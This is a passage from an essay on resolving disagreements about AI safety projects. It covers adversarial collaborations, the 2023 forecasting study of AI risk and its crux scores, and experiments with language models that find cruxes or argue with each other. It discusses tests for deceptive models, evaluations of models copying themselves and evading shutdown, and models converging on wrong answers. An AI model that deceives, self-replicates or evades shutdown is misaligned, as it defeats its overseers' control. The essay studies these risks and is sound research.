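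The dispute about faces was probably easier to settle because it concerned one effect, which the experiments could measure directly. The consciousness researchers were testing what two broad theories imply about particular parts of the brain, and either side could give up an implication and keep the theory. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up test of both theories in monkeys and mice. Supporters of integrated information theory had said that denser recordings in animals might resolve the question of synchrony.

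The main value of such a project may be to people who haven't taken a side. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) makes this point, as did Kahneman. It matters for grants because the person deciding is often not one of the people arguing. If two researchers test a safety tool and the result changes a funder's decision, the test has succeeded even if neither researcher changes their mind. Isch and colleagues surveyed only the participants, so their survey can't show how often this happens.

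### Which disputes about safety projects could be tested

The best candidates for adversarial collaboration are disputes like the one about faces. Christiano and Habryka disagreed about whether ordinary training on good sample conversations would have made a chatbot about as appealing as RLHF did. They could train two copies of one base model, one with each method, spend the same amount on both, and let users choose between them without knowing which is which. This would isolate the effect of the training method better than comparing OpenAI's models, which may differ in several ways. Before starting, they would have to agree on what counts as "about as appealing", for example that users prefer the RLHF version no more than 55% of the time. The result wouldn't fully settle what would have happened in 2022, because people who have used chatbots for years may want different things from them.

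Part of the case for the deception-detection tool could be tested too. A sceptic could build some models that deceive their developer and some that don't, and the tool's makers could try to tell them apart. The two sides might disagree about whether artificial examples resemble the real danger, but they could argue about that before the test and let the sceptic choose the examples. It is much harder to test whether a developer would hold back a profitable model that the tool flagged as deceptive. The developer can promise to do so, but a sceptic has no reason to treat that promise as evidence.

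The claim that publishing safety research speeds up rivals is somewhere in between. Suppose an interpretability group has 40 papers ready. It could publish 20, chosen at random, and hold back the rest for a year. An arbiter would then look for each paper's idea in the work of teams trying to build more capable AI. Those teams would probably have discovered some of the withheld ideas themselves, so the effect of publication would be the difference between how many published and how many withheld ideas they used.

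One weakness of this design is that companies keep much of their work secret, so the arbiter would miss some uses of the ideas. Another is that a few findings may have most of the impact, as Hobbhahn and Chan expected. If one paper in 50 contains an idea that matters, there is a 67% chance that none of the 20 published papers does. James Payor, who thought publishing Anthropic's work on transformer circuits had probably done harm, could reasonably remain worried after a result of zero. A survey of what happened to the field's most influential papers might persuade him more, although it would lack a random comparison.

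The opponents should also check beforehand that the result could change someone's verdict. The blogger 1a3orn supported publication despite expecting it to speed up capabilities, so to change his verdict the opponents would have to test the benefit he was counting on, such as whether interpretability tools improve faster when thousands of people can use them.

Time is a bigger problem in AI safety than in psychology. According to *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, ARC-COGITATE's history of the project, the consciousness test took seven years from the first planning meeting to publication, partly because of the pandemic. If a test of an AI safety method took that long, hardly anyone would still be using the systems it tested. Small tests are therefore more practical, and language models may help with the early stages of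 design.

Nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will cause a catastrophe decades from now. Testing today's models won't settle the disagreement either if both sides expect the same result, as Christiano and many of his critics would. But opponents can look for earlier events that they predict differently, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in a collaboration on AI risk that used forecasts instead of experiments.

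## The 2023 trial on AI risk and how it scored cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute studies how people make and use forecasts. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which people estimated the chance of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other causes. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 forecasters, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The organisers encouraged them to forecast accurately and to give reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

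The four-month tournament did little to narrow the disagreement between AI experts and superforecasters about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Some readers doubted that the tournament had been a fair test. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about extinction and had too little time to absorb them alongside a dozen other topics.

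In April and May 2023 the institute ran a second study, on AI alone, with fewer people and more time. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), though the opponents designed forecasting questions together instead of experiments. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

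### Eight weeks of argument

The institute picked 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two experts, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected each to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of this group.

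All 22 participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, an event the study calls U. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

For eight weeks the concerned participants and the sceptics read, argued on a private forum and had regular video calls with someone from the other group. On each call, the pair summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the trial and the median sceptic 80, partly because the sceptics had extra reading and sessions with AI risk experts.

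Participants and staff thought of about 250 possible cruxes. The staff turned 33 of them into precise questions that would resolve by 2030, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. They spent about an hour on each of four further questions. Three of these were closely related to questions among the 33, and the fourth was about economic growth up to 2070.

By the end of the trial, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even this small convergence was due in good part to the news. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and governments and the public were starting to react. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them, including the person who moved furthest (from 60% to 30%), said they did so because of this reaction or the regulation they now expected.

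Arguments did have some effect. One concerned participant had been relying on what happened to other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared, and found the record less bleak than expected. Another began giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone. One sceptic raised their estimate from 0.4% to 1.1% after thinking about a period in which AI systems are gaining control over people but aren't yet clearly superior to them. But the study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much similar people who didn't take part changed their views over the same two months.

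Misunderstanding between the groups doesn't seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, participants wrote the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group's account of the sceptical case closely matched the sceptics' own: extinction needs many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics described the concerned group's case about as well. The researchers judged the answers themselves, though, and some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer. Still, Alexander's explanation looks much weaker than it did after the tournament.

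### Scoring a question for one person

A crux, as defined so far, either reverses someone's verdict or doesn't, but forecasts usually shift by degrees. If AI learned to copy itself and avoid shutdown, someone might raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 28%, which is a real change of mind even without reversing their verdict. The institute uses a score called the value of information (VOI) to measure how much a question could shift someone's forecast.

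To measure the size of a shift from q to p, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no event, with base-10 logarithms, it is

KL(p‖q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is zero if p and q are equal. VOI takes the shift that would follow each answer to the question C and weights it by the probability of that answer:

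VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C)‖P(U)).

In the study's own example, Alice puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show this self-copying behaviour by 2030, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if it does. The researchers asked participants for only these three numbers because they determine the fourth, the estimate if the behaviour doesn't appear. Alice's must be 15.7% for her overall figure to be 20%. The KL divergence is 0.00797 for the shift to 28% and 0.00267 for the shift to 15.7%, so her VOI is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or 0.0045.

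The natural comparison for that number is the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Forecasters often use a log score, the logarithm of the probability they gave to what occurred. Alice would score log 0.2, or −0.70, if there were a catastrophe and log 0.8, or −0.10, if there weren't. Her expected score, using her own probabilities, is −0.217. Someone who knew the answer would score zero, so certainty would improve her expected score by 0.217. The answer to the question about self-copying would improve it by 0.0045, or 2.08% of that maximum. This is roughly what the best questions achieved for the concerned group.

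The researchers chose logarithms partly because many of the sceptics' forecasts were close to zero. They thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But the KL divergence is almost nine times larger for the second move (0.0015 against 0.00017). The first move scores higher only when the divergence is expressed as a share of the maximum (4.9% against 0.8%). The choice between these two versions of the score can therefore change how the two groups compare.

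VOI also differs from EVPI, because it takes no account of whether anyone would make a better decision.

The rule that gave Alice's fourth number also means that people with consistent beliefs can't expect to become more worried on average, because if they did, they should be more worried already. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1%. On a call, one sceptic asked how likely the next seven years were to change their forecast, and guessed perhaps 50%, with the change almost certainly upwards. It then occurred to the sceptic that "maybe that means my forecast is too low", and they multiplied it by ten.

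### Scoring a question for two people

The score for a pair of people is the value of discrimination (VOD), which is the current gap between their forecasts minus the gap expected once the answer to question C is known. The gap is the sum of the KL divergences of each forecast from the other. C is a convergent crux if VOD is positive, meaning its answer should bring the two closer together, and a divergent crux if VOD is negative, meaning its answer should drive them apart.

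Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two people who disagree about whether AGI will arrive:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI arrives | 99% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 60% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 60% | 0.4% |

The gap is now 0.91 in one direction and 0.37 in the other, or 1.28 in total. If AGI arrives, both will be at 60% and the gap will be zero. If it doesn't, Bob will drop to 0.4% and the gap will grow to about 1.53.

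Alice and Bob disagree about how likely AGI is, so the researchers take the geometric mean of their odds. Alice's odds are 99 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 99, so the mean is 1 to 1, or 50%. The expected gap is therefore half of 1.53, or about 0.77. That makes VOD about 0.5, so answering the question should close around 40% of the gap.

AGI isn't a double crux for this pair, because only Bob's forecast depends on whether it arrives; Alice's is 60% either way. Neither of them believes the 50% figure. Alice is nearly certain that AGI will arrive, so she expects the gap to almost disappear. Bob is nearly certain that it won't, so he expects the gap to widen to about 1.52. The VOD score is a compromise between these two expectations.

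### Different questions for the two groups

The table gives some of the results. Each figure is the median participant's VOI as a share of the maximum, and every question has a deadline of 2030 or earlier.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 2.43% | 0% |
| Will two major powers be officially at war for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0.00% |
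| Will there be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who have studied it accept? | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Will evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk from AI at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Will top superforecasters be 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100? | 0% | 0.45% |
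| Will the US economy grow by an average of at least 4% a year? | 0% | 0% |

Each group would learn most if people it already trusts changed their minds. The five alignment researchers in the top row include Christiano, Nanda and Shah. If three of the five halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. One sceptic explained that if these researchers' reasoning wasn't persuasive now, there was no obvious reason to follow them when they changed their minds.

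Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating a change of mind among careful people as a sign that important evidence had turned up. The participants probably weren't planning to copy their peers. These questions are good predictors but poor guides to research, because a funder who learns that Christiano's opinion matters to a colleague still has to find out what would change Christiano's opinion.

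Both groups put the chance of alignment being solved at 5%. If it were solved, the concerned group's median forecast would fall to 2% and the sceptics' would stay at 0.10%. The sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments for danger, were also unmoved by a theoretical argument for safety. They cared more about whether anyone would have the means to kill everybody, and whether real AI systems would seize power when they could.

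Several popular topics mattered to hardly anyone. The median person in both groups got nothing from knowing about economic growth, whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release, or whether AI would divide Democrats from Republicans. The wording of some questions may explain this. For example, growth of 4% a year wouldn't be very surprising even without AI, since the US economy grew that fast for several years in the late 1990s.

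The rankings are unreliable. With 11 people in a group, one or two different recruits could reorder much of the list. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the participants to test how much the order depended on chance, only a few questions kept their places. The order also depends on the score used, as the question about evaluators is eighth for the sceptics by raw VOI but second as a share of the maximum. That share was 0.90% after the sceptics had spent an hour on the question, but only 0.05% for almost the same question when they had spent ten minutes on it.

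Even the best question for each participant was only a small fraction as informative as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. The fraction was 5.3% for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic.

### The best shared crux

The strongest convergent crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can make effective plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The researchers scored every question for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. One of the two versions of this question closed more of the gap than any other question due by 2030 in 49 pairs, compared with seven pairs for the runner-up.

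Learning whether evaluators find the abilities would close about 5% of the gap for the median pair, whom the study calls Blake and Yael. Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%. If evaluators find the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, widening the gap from 22.7 points to about 30. If they don't, Yael would go down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Blake thinks there is a 15% chance that evaluators will find the abilities, and Yael thinks there is a 31.5% chance. Using a compromise of 22% to weight the two outcomes, the expected gap is about one percentage point smaller than today's.

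The best question the group found would most likely bring the two sides closer through a negative finding, which would lead the concerned side to lower its risk estimate slightly. A positive finding would raise the sceptics' median estimate tenfold, to 1%, but they gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

Yael expects the average gap after 2030 to be the same as it is now, not one point smaller, because Yael's 22.9% is already the average of 30.5% and 19.4%, weighted by Yael's own 31.5% chance of a positive finding. The whole reduction comes from using 22% in place of 31.5%, which amounts to giving Blake's opinion some weight. So when a question is said to "close 5% of the gap", one of the two people may have no reason to agree.

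The same calculation can also identify questions the two groups could bet on. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the sceptics' VOI using the concerned group's probabilities for each question, to see how much that group expected the sceptics to learn. For the question about evaluators, this raised the median more than a hundredfold. The groups disagree about the likely answer to that question, so they could bet on it without agreeing about what will happen in 2100.

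People in the concerned group disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some would worry more because dangerous AI would be closer than they had thought, while others would worry less because evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time. At least one thought the two effects might cancel out.

The strongest divergent crux was whether three of the five alignment researchers would halve their estimates of catastrophe. Riley, who was concerned, put the probability of catastrophe at 30% and would lower it to 15% if they did, or raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at no more than one in a million, would keep her estimate either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so the most likely outcome is that only Riley's estimate changes, and it rises. The expected gap between Riley and Claire is about 10% wider than the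 present one.

### Disagreements that 2030 won't settle

The two groups disagreed mostly about later decades. Both expected AI to outdo people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would need people for a long time, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy what it had invented.

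The two groups also disagreed more about when AI would do great harm than about whether it would. Both gave forecasts for a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low well-being. The median forecasts for the next thousand years were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, compared with 35% and 7.6% for the period before 2100.

A different definition of U might therefore have sorted people differently. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study had similar probabilities to the concerned group, except that they thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome from AI. Someone who mainly fears that AI will lead to a permanent dictatorship could also be very worried about AI and still give a low probability on the study's main question.

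The two groups' forecasts reflected a deeper disagreement about how to reason. The sceptics thought extinction would require a long chain of events, each of which might not happen. The concerned group thought the same about survival, as Soares did in his reply to Carlsmith. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fate of animals that met a more intelligent species. People who differ over which of these comparisons to trust can agree on every observation up to 2030 and still draw different conclusions. A list of forecasting questions can diagnose their disagreement well but does little to resolve it.

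### Why the scores don't give a project's sign

None of the questions was about whether a particular safety project does good, and it is hard to judge one from the answers. If the deception-detection tool cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth and had no other effects, Yael's estimate would fall from 22.9% to 20.6% and Blake's from 0.2% to 0.18%. They would disagree about how much the tool is worth but agree that it helps. One sceptic in the study said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same policies as a 25% chance.

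The level of risk can affect whether a project helps or harms if the project trades one danger against another, as the policy of keeping AI in a few hands does. But two people who both put the risk at 25% can still disagree about whether the testing tool helps, because one expects developers to hold back a model that fails the test and the other expects them to treat a pass as permission to rush. Christiano and Habryka disagreed in this way about what research on RLHF had caused, and their argument didn't require either of them to estimate the probability of extinction.

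The conditional forecasts don't fill this gap. In one of the longer questions, the concerned group's median was 18% if the US government adopted at least five of a list of 12 AI policies and 28% if it didn't. The ten-point difference may not measure the benefit of regulation, because participants were mostly saying what they would believe in a world where the policies had passed, and such a world might differ from this one in many other ways. Its politicians might be more careful in general, or something frightening might have forced them to act.

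An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI is dangerous and a 70% chance that it is fairly safe. Governments regulate in 80% of the dangerous worlds, because they see warning signs, but in only 10% of the safe ones. Regulation cuts the risk of catastrophe by a quarter in both, from 40% to 30% in the dangerous worlds and from 4% to 3% in the safe ones.

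A perfectly informed forecaster would then put the probability of catastrophe at 24% if governments regulate and 7% if they don't. Regulation helps in every possible world, but news of it should make people more worried because it probably means AI is dangerous. Anyone who judged the policy by these conditional forecasts would wrongly conclude that regulation increases the risk.

The study's question about growth had the same ambiguity. Participants considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 thought such growth would go with a higher risk of catastrophe, eight with a lower one, and four saw no difference. Some would take it as evidence that people had learned to control very capable AI, and others as evidence that very capable AI existed. Both interpretations leave open whether faster growth itself makes a catastrophe more likely.

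To show whether the grant for the tool would help or harm, the forecasters would need a different question. A funder could ask them to suppose that she decides on the grant by tossing a coin. The result of the toss is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome, so any difference between their forecasts for heads and for tails must be the effect they expect the grant to have. She would also do better to ask about something nearer than extinction, such as whether the developer will delay its next release after a failed test. A single grant is unlikely to change the chance of extinction by an amount that anyone can estimate, but it might change the chance of a delay by several percentage points. She could then compare the answers with her break-even probability.

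The answers still deserve only limited trust. Little research exists on whether people are good at conditional forecasts, and the study gives some grounds for doubt. One question concerned two AI disasters within three years, the second much deadlier or costlier than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe, if this happened, was 37%. After an hour, it was 17%, which was below their initial forecast made without assuming the disasters. Assuming the disasters now slightly lowered their forecast instead of raising it, perhaps because people had time to imagine governments responding.

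People may also be wrong about what will change their minds. Concerned participants mostly said new AI policies wouldn't change their forecasts much, but during the same two months, several of them lowered their forecasts because politicians had begun to take AI seriously.

### What has happened since

The institute has begun to check forecasts from the 2022 tournament against events. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects from renewable energy to AI benchmarks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these questions. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at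 the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

This counts against the sceptics of 2023, most of whom were superforecasters from that tournament and who relied heavily on AI taking a long time to develop. It is less informative about their opponents, because the institute recruited the concerned group separately. Faster progress also settles only part of the argument, since the sceptics already expected very capable AI this century. A mathematics medal has little bearing on their doubts about whether AI would want to kill everyone or manage to do so.

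One of the 2023 questions asked whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems by 2030. A solution counts only if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers agrees that prompts to an AI system produced its key pieces. The sceptics thought this more likely than the concerned group did, giving it a 20% chance compared with 10%.

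Whether AI would solve such a problem was a very weak crux. The median sceptic's VOI was zero, and the median concerned participant's was 0.29% of the maximum. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved the problem and about 24% if it didn't. A solution would have astonished most people in 2023, but it would do little to reduce the disagreement between the two groups.

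Most of the study's questions can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Some can't resolve early at all, because the question about superforecasters requires a new survey of them in 2030 and the question about economic growth needs figures for the whole period. A single alarming incident wouldn't be enough for the best shared crux, which requires evaluators to find all three abilities in real-world conditions or a close simulation. Another of the stronger convergent cruxes requires the computing power needed for a leading result to fall a hundredfold within one month, so steady improvement over years wouldn't count, however large the total.

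One question was whether an AI system in 2030 will be more accurate than the median of ten superforecasters on 100 standard questions. The concerned group put the chance at 33% and the sceptics at 19%. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* says that AI forecasters have already come close to the best humans and are improving quickly. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disagrees, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. It says that language models haven't equalled its forecasters in its work for clients, but admits that the sample is small. It also points out that professional forecasters have beaten the models in every quarterly contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. Those contests use short-term questions, where new information arrives quickly and forecasters soon find out whether they were right. Neither people nor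 AI systems have these advantages when they make forecasts about 2100 or predict what would change those forecasts.

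## Language models that look for cruxes

The participants and staff of the 2023 trial thought of about 250 possible cruxes for a single question about AI risk. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate between 243 and 359 different possible cruxes for each of 15 forecasting questions, at about 78 cents a question. The lists read sensibly, but it is much harder to find out whether anyone's verdict depends on these cruxes than to generate them.

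### Asking for cruxes in advance

Reber and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can identify in advance what its own forecasts will depend on. They wrote 11 prompts for the 15 questions. One prompt told the model to write a debate in which two forecasters became more specific with each exchange, then list the factual questions they disagreed on. Another told it to suppose that the consensus forecast had turned out badly wrong and explain why.

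They also had a model forecast each event about 30 times and compared the finished forecasts in pairs. In this method, a crux is a factual question that two forecasts answer differently and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. One event was the possible bankruptcy of Frontier, an American budget airline. In advance, the model had generated the question of whether Frontier would keep enough cash, but the forecasts differed on more specific questions, such as how much a rival airline's recent bankruptcy mattered.

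To compare the two lists, the researchers took 25 cruxes from each, grouped the equivalent ones, and counted the groups that contained cruxes from both lists. On the 15 questions, 40% of the groups did, compared with 71% if the list labels were shuffled at random. On a second set of forecasts, for 59 college basketball games, the share was 13%, compared with 39% for shuffled labels. A list of cruxes made in advance therefore differs from the disagreements that actually arise.

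The result on the 15 questions may simply reflect that the forecasts drew on web searches the model naming the cruxes didn't have. In basketball, the model had the same scouting reports that the forecasts used, so missing information can't explain the result there. Vague wording doesn't fully explain the results either. Asking for more specific cruxes narrowed the basketball gap from 25 points to 16, but only because the figure expected by chance fell. Taking the cruxes from one finished forecast worked better, though in basketball this still covered only 29% of the cruxes that came from comparing many forecasts.

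The basketball test used small models. It also counted every crux equally, so the missing ones may have been trivial. Reber and colleagues didn't test whether learning the answers would change a forecast, or whether either list would help a person decide.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the answers to a model's questions move forecasts, using prices on the betting site Polymarket. The model reads up to ten news articles about a question that people are betting on, then proposes one yes-or-no question that should be settled within 30 days. Another model later works out the answer and when it became known. The score is the KL divergence between the market's average prices in the 24 hours before and after that moment. VOI in the 2023 trial was based on the same measure, but the researchers had to rely on people's guesses about what would change their minds.

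Dai and colleagues tested eight models on 293 questions. The best models narrowly beat a baseline that picked a random moment and measured how far the price moved around it. Reber and colleagues report scores of 0.016 bits for the strongest model and 0.007 for the baseline. If every market had stood at 50%, those scores would correspond to price moves of about seven and five percentage points. The weaker models did not beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin.

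Scores correlated strongly with models' general ability (0.90), so the stronger models released since then would probably do better. The test may also undercount good cruxes, because if the answer to a question leaks out over several weeks, the market price will already have moved by the time the answer is official. But nobody runs a liquid market on whether an AI safety grant does good, so a funder can't score a model's suggestions this way.

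### Two models that are allowed to change their minds

A model can also look for a crux by talking with another model. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts double crux to the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than the people overseeing them. The usual proposal is a debate, in which two models defend opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. But a model can win a debate by being persuasive.

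In the alternative, each model reads the other's argument, names the crux of their disagreement, updates its confidence, and keeps its answer or adopts the other model's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. The researchers used multiple-choice questions at graduate level or harder, and kept 620 cases in which two models gave different answers, one of them correct. Small models acted as judges. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three sets of questions and two judges.

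| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with no help | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Judge after a debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Judge after two separate opinions | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Judge after a search for cruxes | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| The better of the two models, alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

The search for cruxes beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judge and question set, and by 13 points on average. But debate is a weak baseline here, since the judges did better with two separate opinions, from models that had not interacted, than after a debate. For GPT-4o and Claude, separate opinions also beat the search for cruxes, and accepting Claude's first answer would have beaten both.

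One reason is that the models gave in too easily. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its moves, which looks more like deference than weighing a crux. The models nearly always ended in agreement, and the judge whose choices the researchers counted accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Since that judge was right only about 63% of the time, more than a third of the agreed answers must have been wrong. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an agreement trap. Models that kept or adopted a wrong answer usually reported high confidence in it, so their confidence didn't help identify the errors.

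The models that named cruxes were also the only ones free to switch sides, so permission to switch might have produced the whole gain. Stronger judges did about three points worse with the new method than with debate, probably because they could learn from a real argument.

A funder who asks two models about a grant proposal should therefore not be much reassured if they come to agree. The researchers could tell when models had agreed on a wrong answer to an exam question because they had the correct answers, but the funder has none to check against.

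### Mapping disputes from what people have already said

Unlike these two methods, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) starts from what people believe. It draws on 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and 2026, in which many guests discuss the dangers of AI. The method needs no cooperation from the people who disagree.

Models first summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. They then break each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them, and sort the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They also add premises that the argument needs but the speaker left out, as the funder did when she found A3 on her argument map. DeepSeek and Claude do every step separately, and GPT-4.1 compares their work and makes the final decision.

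Next, the models pair optimists with pessimists and look for claims that can't both be true. They call a conflict a root if settling the others wouldn't make it go away. Yann LeCun, who thinks the risks are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible in the long run, had seven conflicts, of which three were roots:

- Will AI become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
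- Could good AI systems stop the bad ones before the damage is permanent?
- Does it matter that people have always found countermeasures to new technology, if this time there is no second chance?

Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable. The models compared 9,182 pairs on existential risk, and the same pattern held across the 7,477 in which they found at least one conflict:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root conflicts |
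|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts make up two-thirds of the root conflicts. Guests often discuss current facts but seldom disagree about them. Values matter more in disagreements about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who is optimistic about them, pointed to measured reductions in loneliness. Andrew Huberman didn't dispute the measurements, but he thinks contact with real people is better.

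The pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so they are far from independent. Koçak and colleagues accounted for this, and the excess of causal conflicts, about 11 points, could plausibly be from 6 to 17 points.

Two doctoral students checked the extraction by working through 30 of the summaries by hand and then reviewing the models' version. They accepted 196 of 200 chains of premises without reservation and found nothing invented. In an earlier round, with output from November 2025, at least one of them had been only partly satisfied with 11 of 109. This is good evidence that models can turn a summary into premises, but models had also written the summaries.

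The figures in the table depend on later steps, which the students didn't check. For existential risk, both working models found the same conflict in 74% of cases, and in 60% they agreed on exactly where it lay. Agreement between models is also weak evidence, as the agreement traps showed. Nobody asked LeCun or Yampolskiy whether the three roots were what they really disagreed about.

Some disagreements about values may also have gone unnoticed, because speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, a larger share than for any other type of premise, and the models had to guess them. Koçak and colleagues reply that the 2023 trial reached a similar conclusion after months of direct argument, when people had every chance to state their values. The trial supports their finding about existential risk.

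Disputes about safety projects may not be mostly causal, though. Keeping AI under the control of a few people and restricting systems that may be able to suffer both raise questions of value that rarely come up in arguments about whether AI will kill everyone. To find out, someone would have to run the method on arguments about particular projects. The comment threads on RLHF and on publishing interpretability research would be a good place to start.

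### What talking to a model does to people's opinions

If the method did find the premise that someone's verdict rests on, a model could discuss it with them, and a 2024 study offers some evidence about what would happen. Thomas Costello and colleagues asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then had GPT-4 respond to that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

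*Just the Facts* (2026), which replicates that study, points out a problem with the measure. The statement that people rate often includes the evidence they gave. Someone who believes in a government plot because of a photograph may learn that the photograph is fake and lower their rating of "the photograph proves there was a plot", but still believe in the plot, in which case the photograph was a reason for the belief but not a crux.

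A model's advantage over ordinary reading may also fade. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared people who discussed their strongest misconception with an AI, people who read a textbook, and people who had a neutral conversation with an AI. After ten days, the first group believed their misconceptions least. After two months, their belief was still 20 points lower than the neutral group's, but only 8 points lower than the textbook readers', and that 8-point difference could have been due to chance.

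Political disputes are closer to a dispute about a grant, since they have no textbook answer. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the experiment in which some people played devil's advocate. People who defended their own view against an AI moved further towards the other side than people who defended it in an essay (effect size 0.43). Among those who argued against their own view, the AI made no clear difference. Only 58 of the 527 participants wrote essays, so both comparisons are rough. The AI seems to have worked mainly by presenting a case that people wouldn't have made for themselves.

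A model can also prompt people to reflect instead of telling them they are wrong. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that such conversations increased intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be mistaken. The effect was moderate (0.41) and just as large two weeks later. Double crux depends most on willingness to be wrong, but the study doesn't show that anyone became better at finding cruxes.

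None of this shows whether a model can improve people's judgement of a safety project. When the belief is a conspiracy theory or a scientific misconception, the researchers know which change in belief is an improvement. But if a model talks a funder out of a grant, her original view may have been right.

### When the model names the wrong crux

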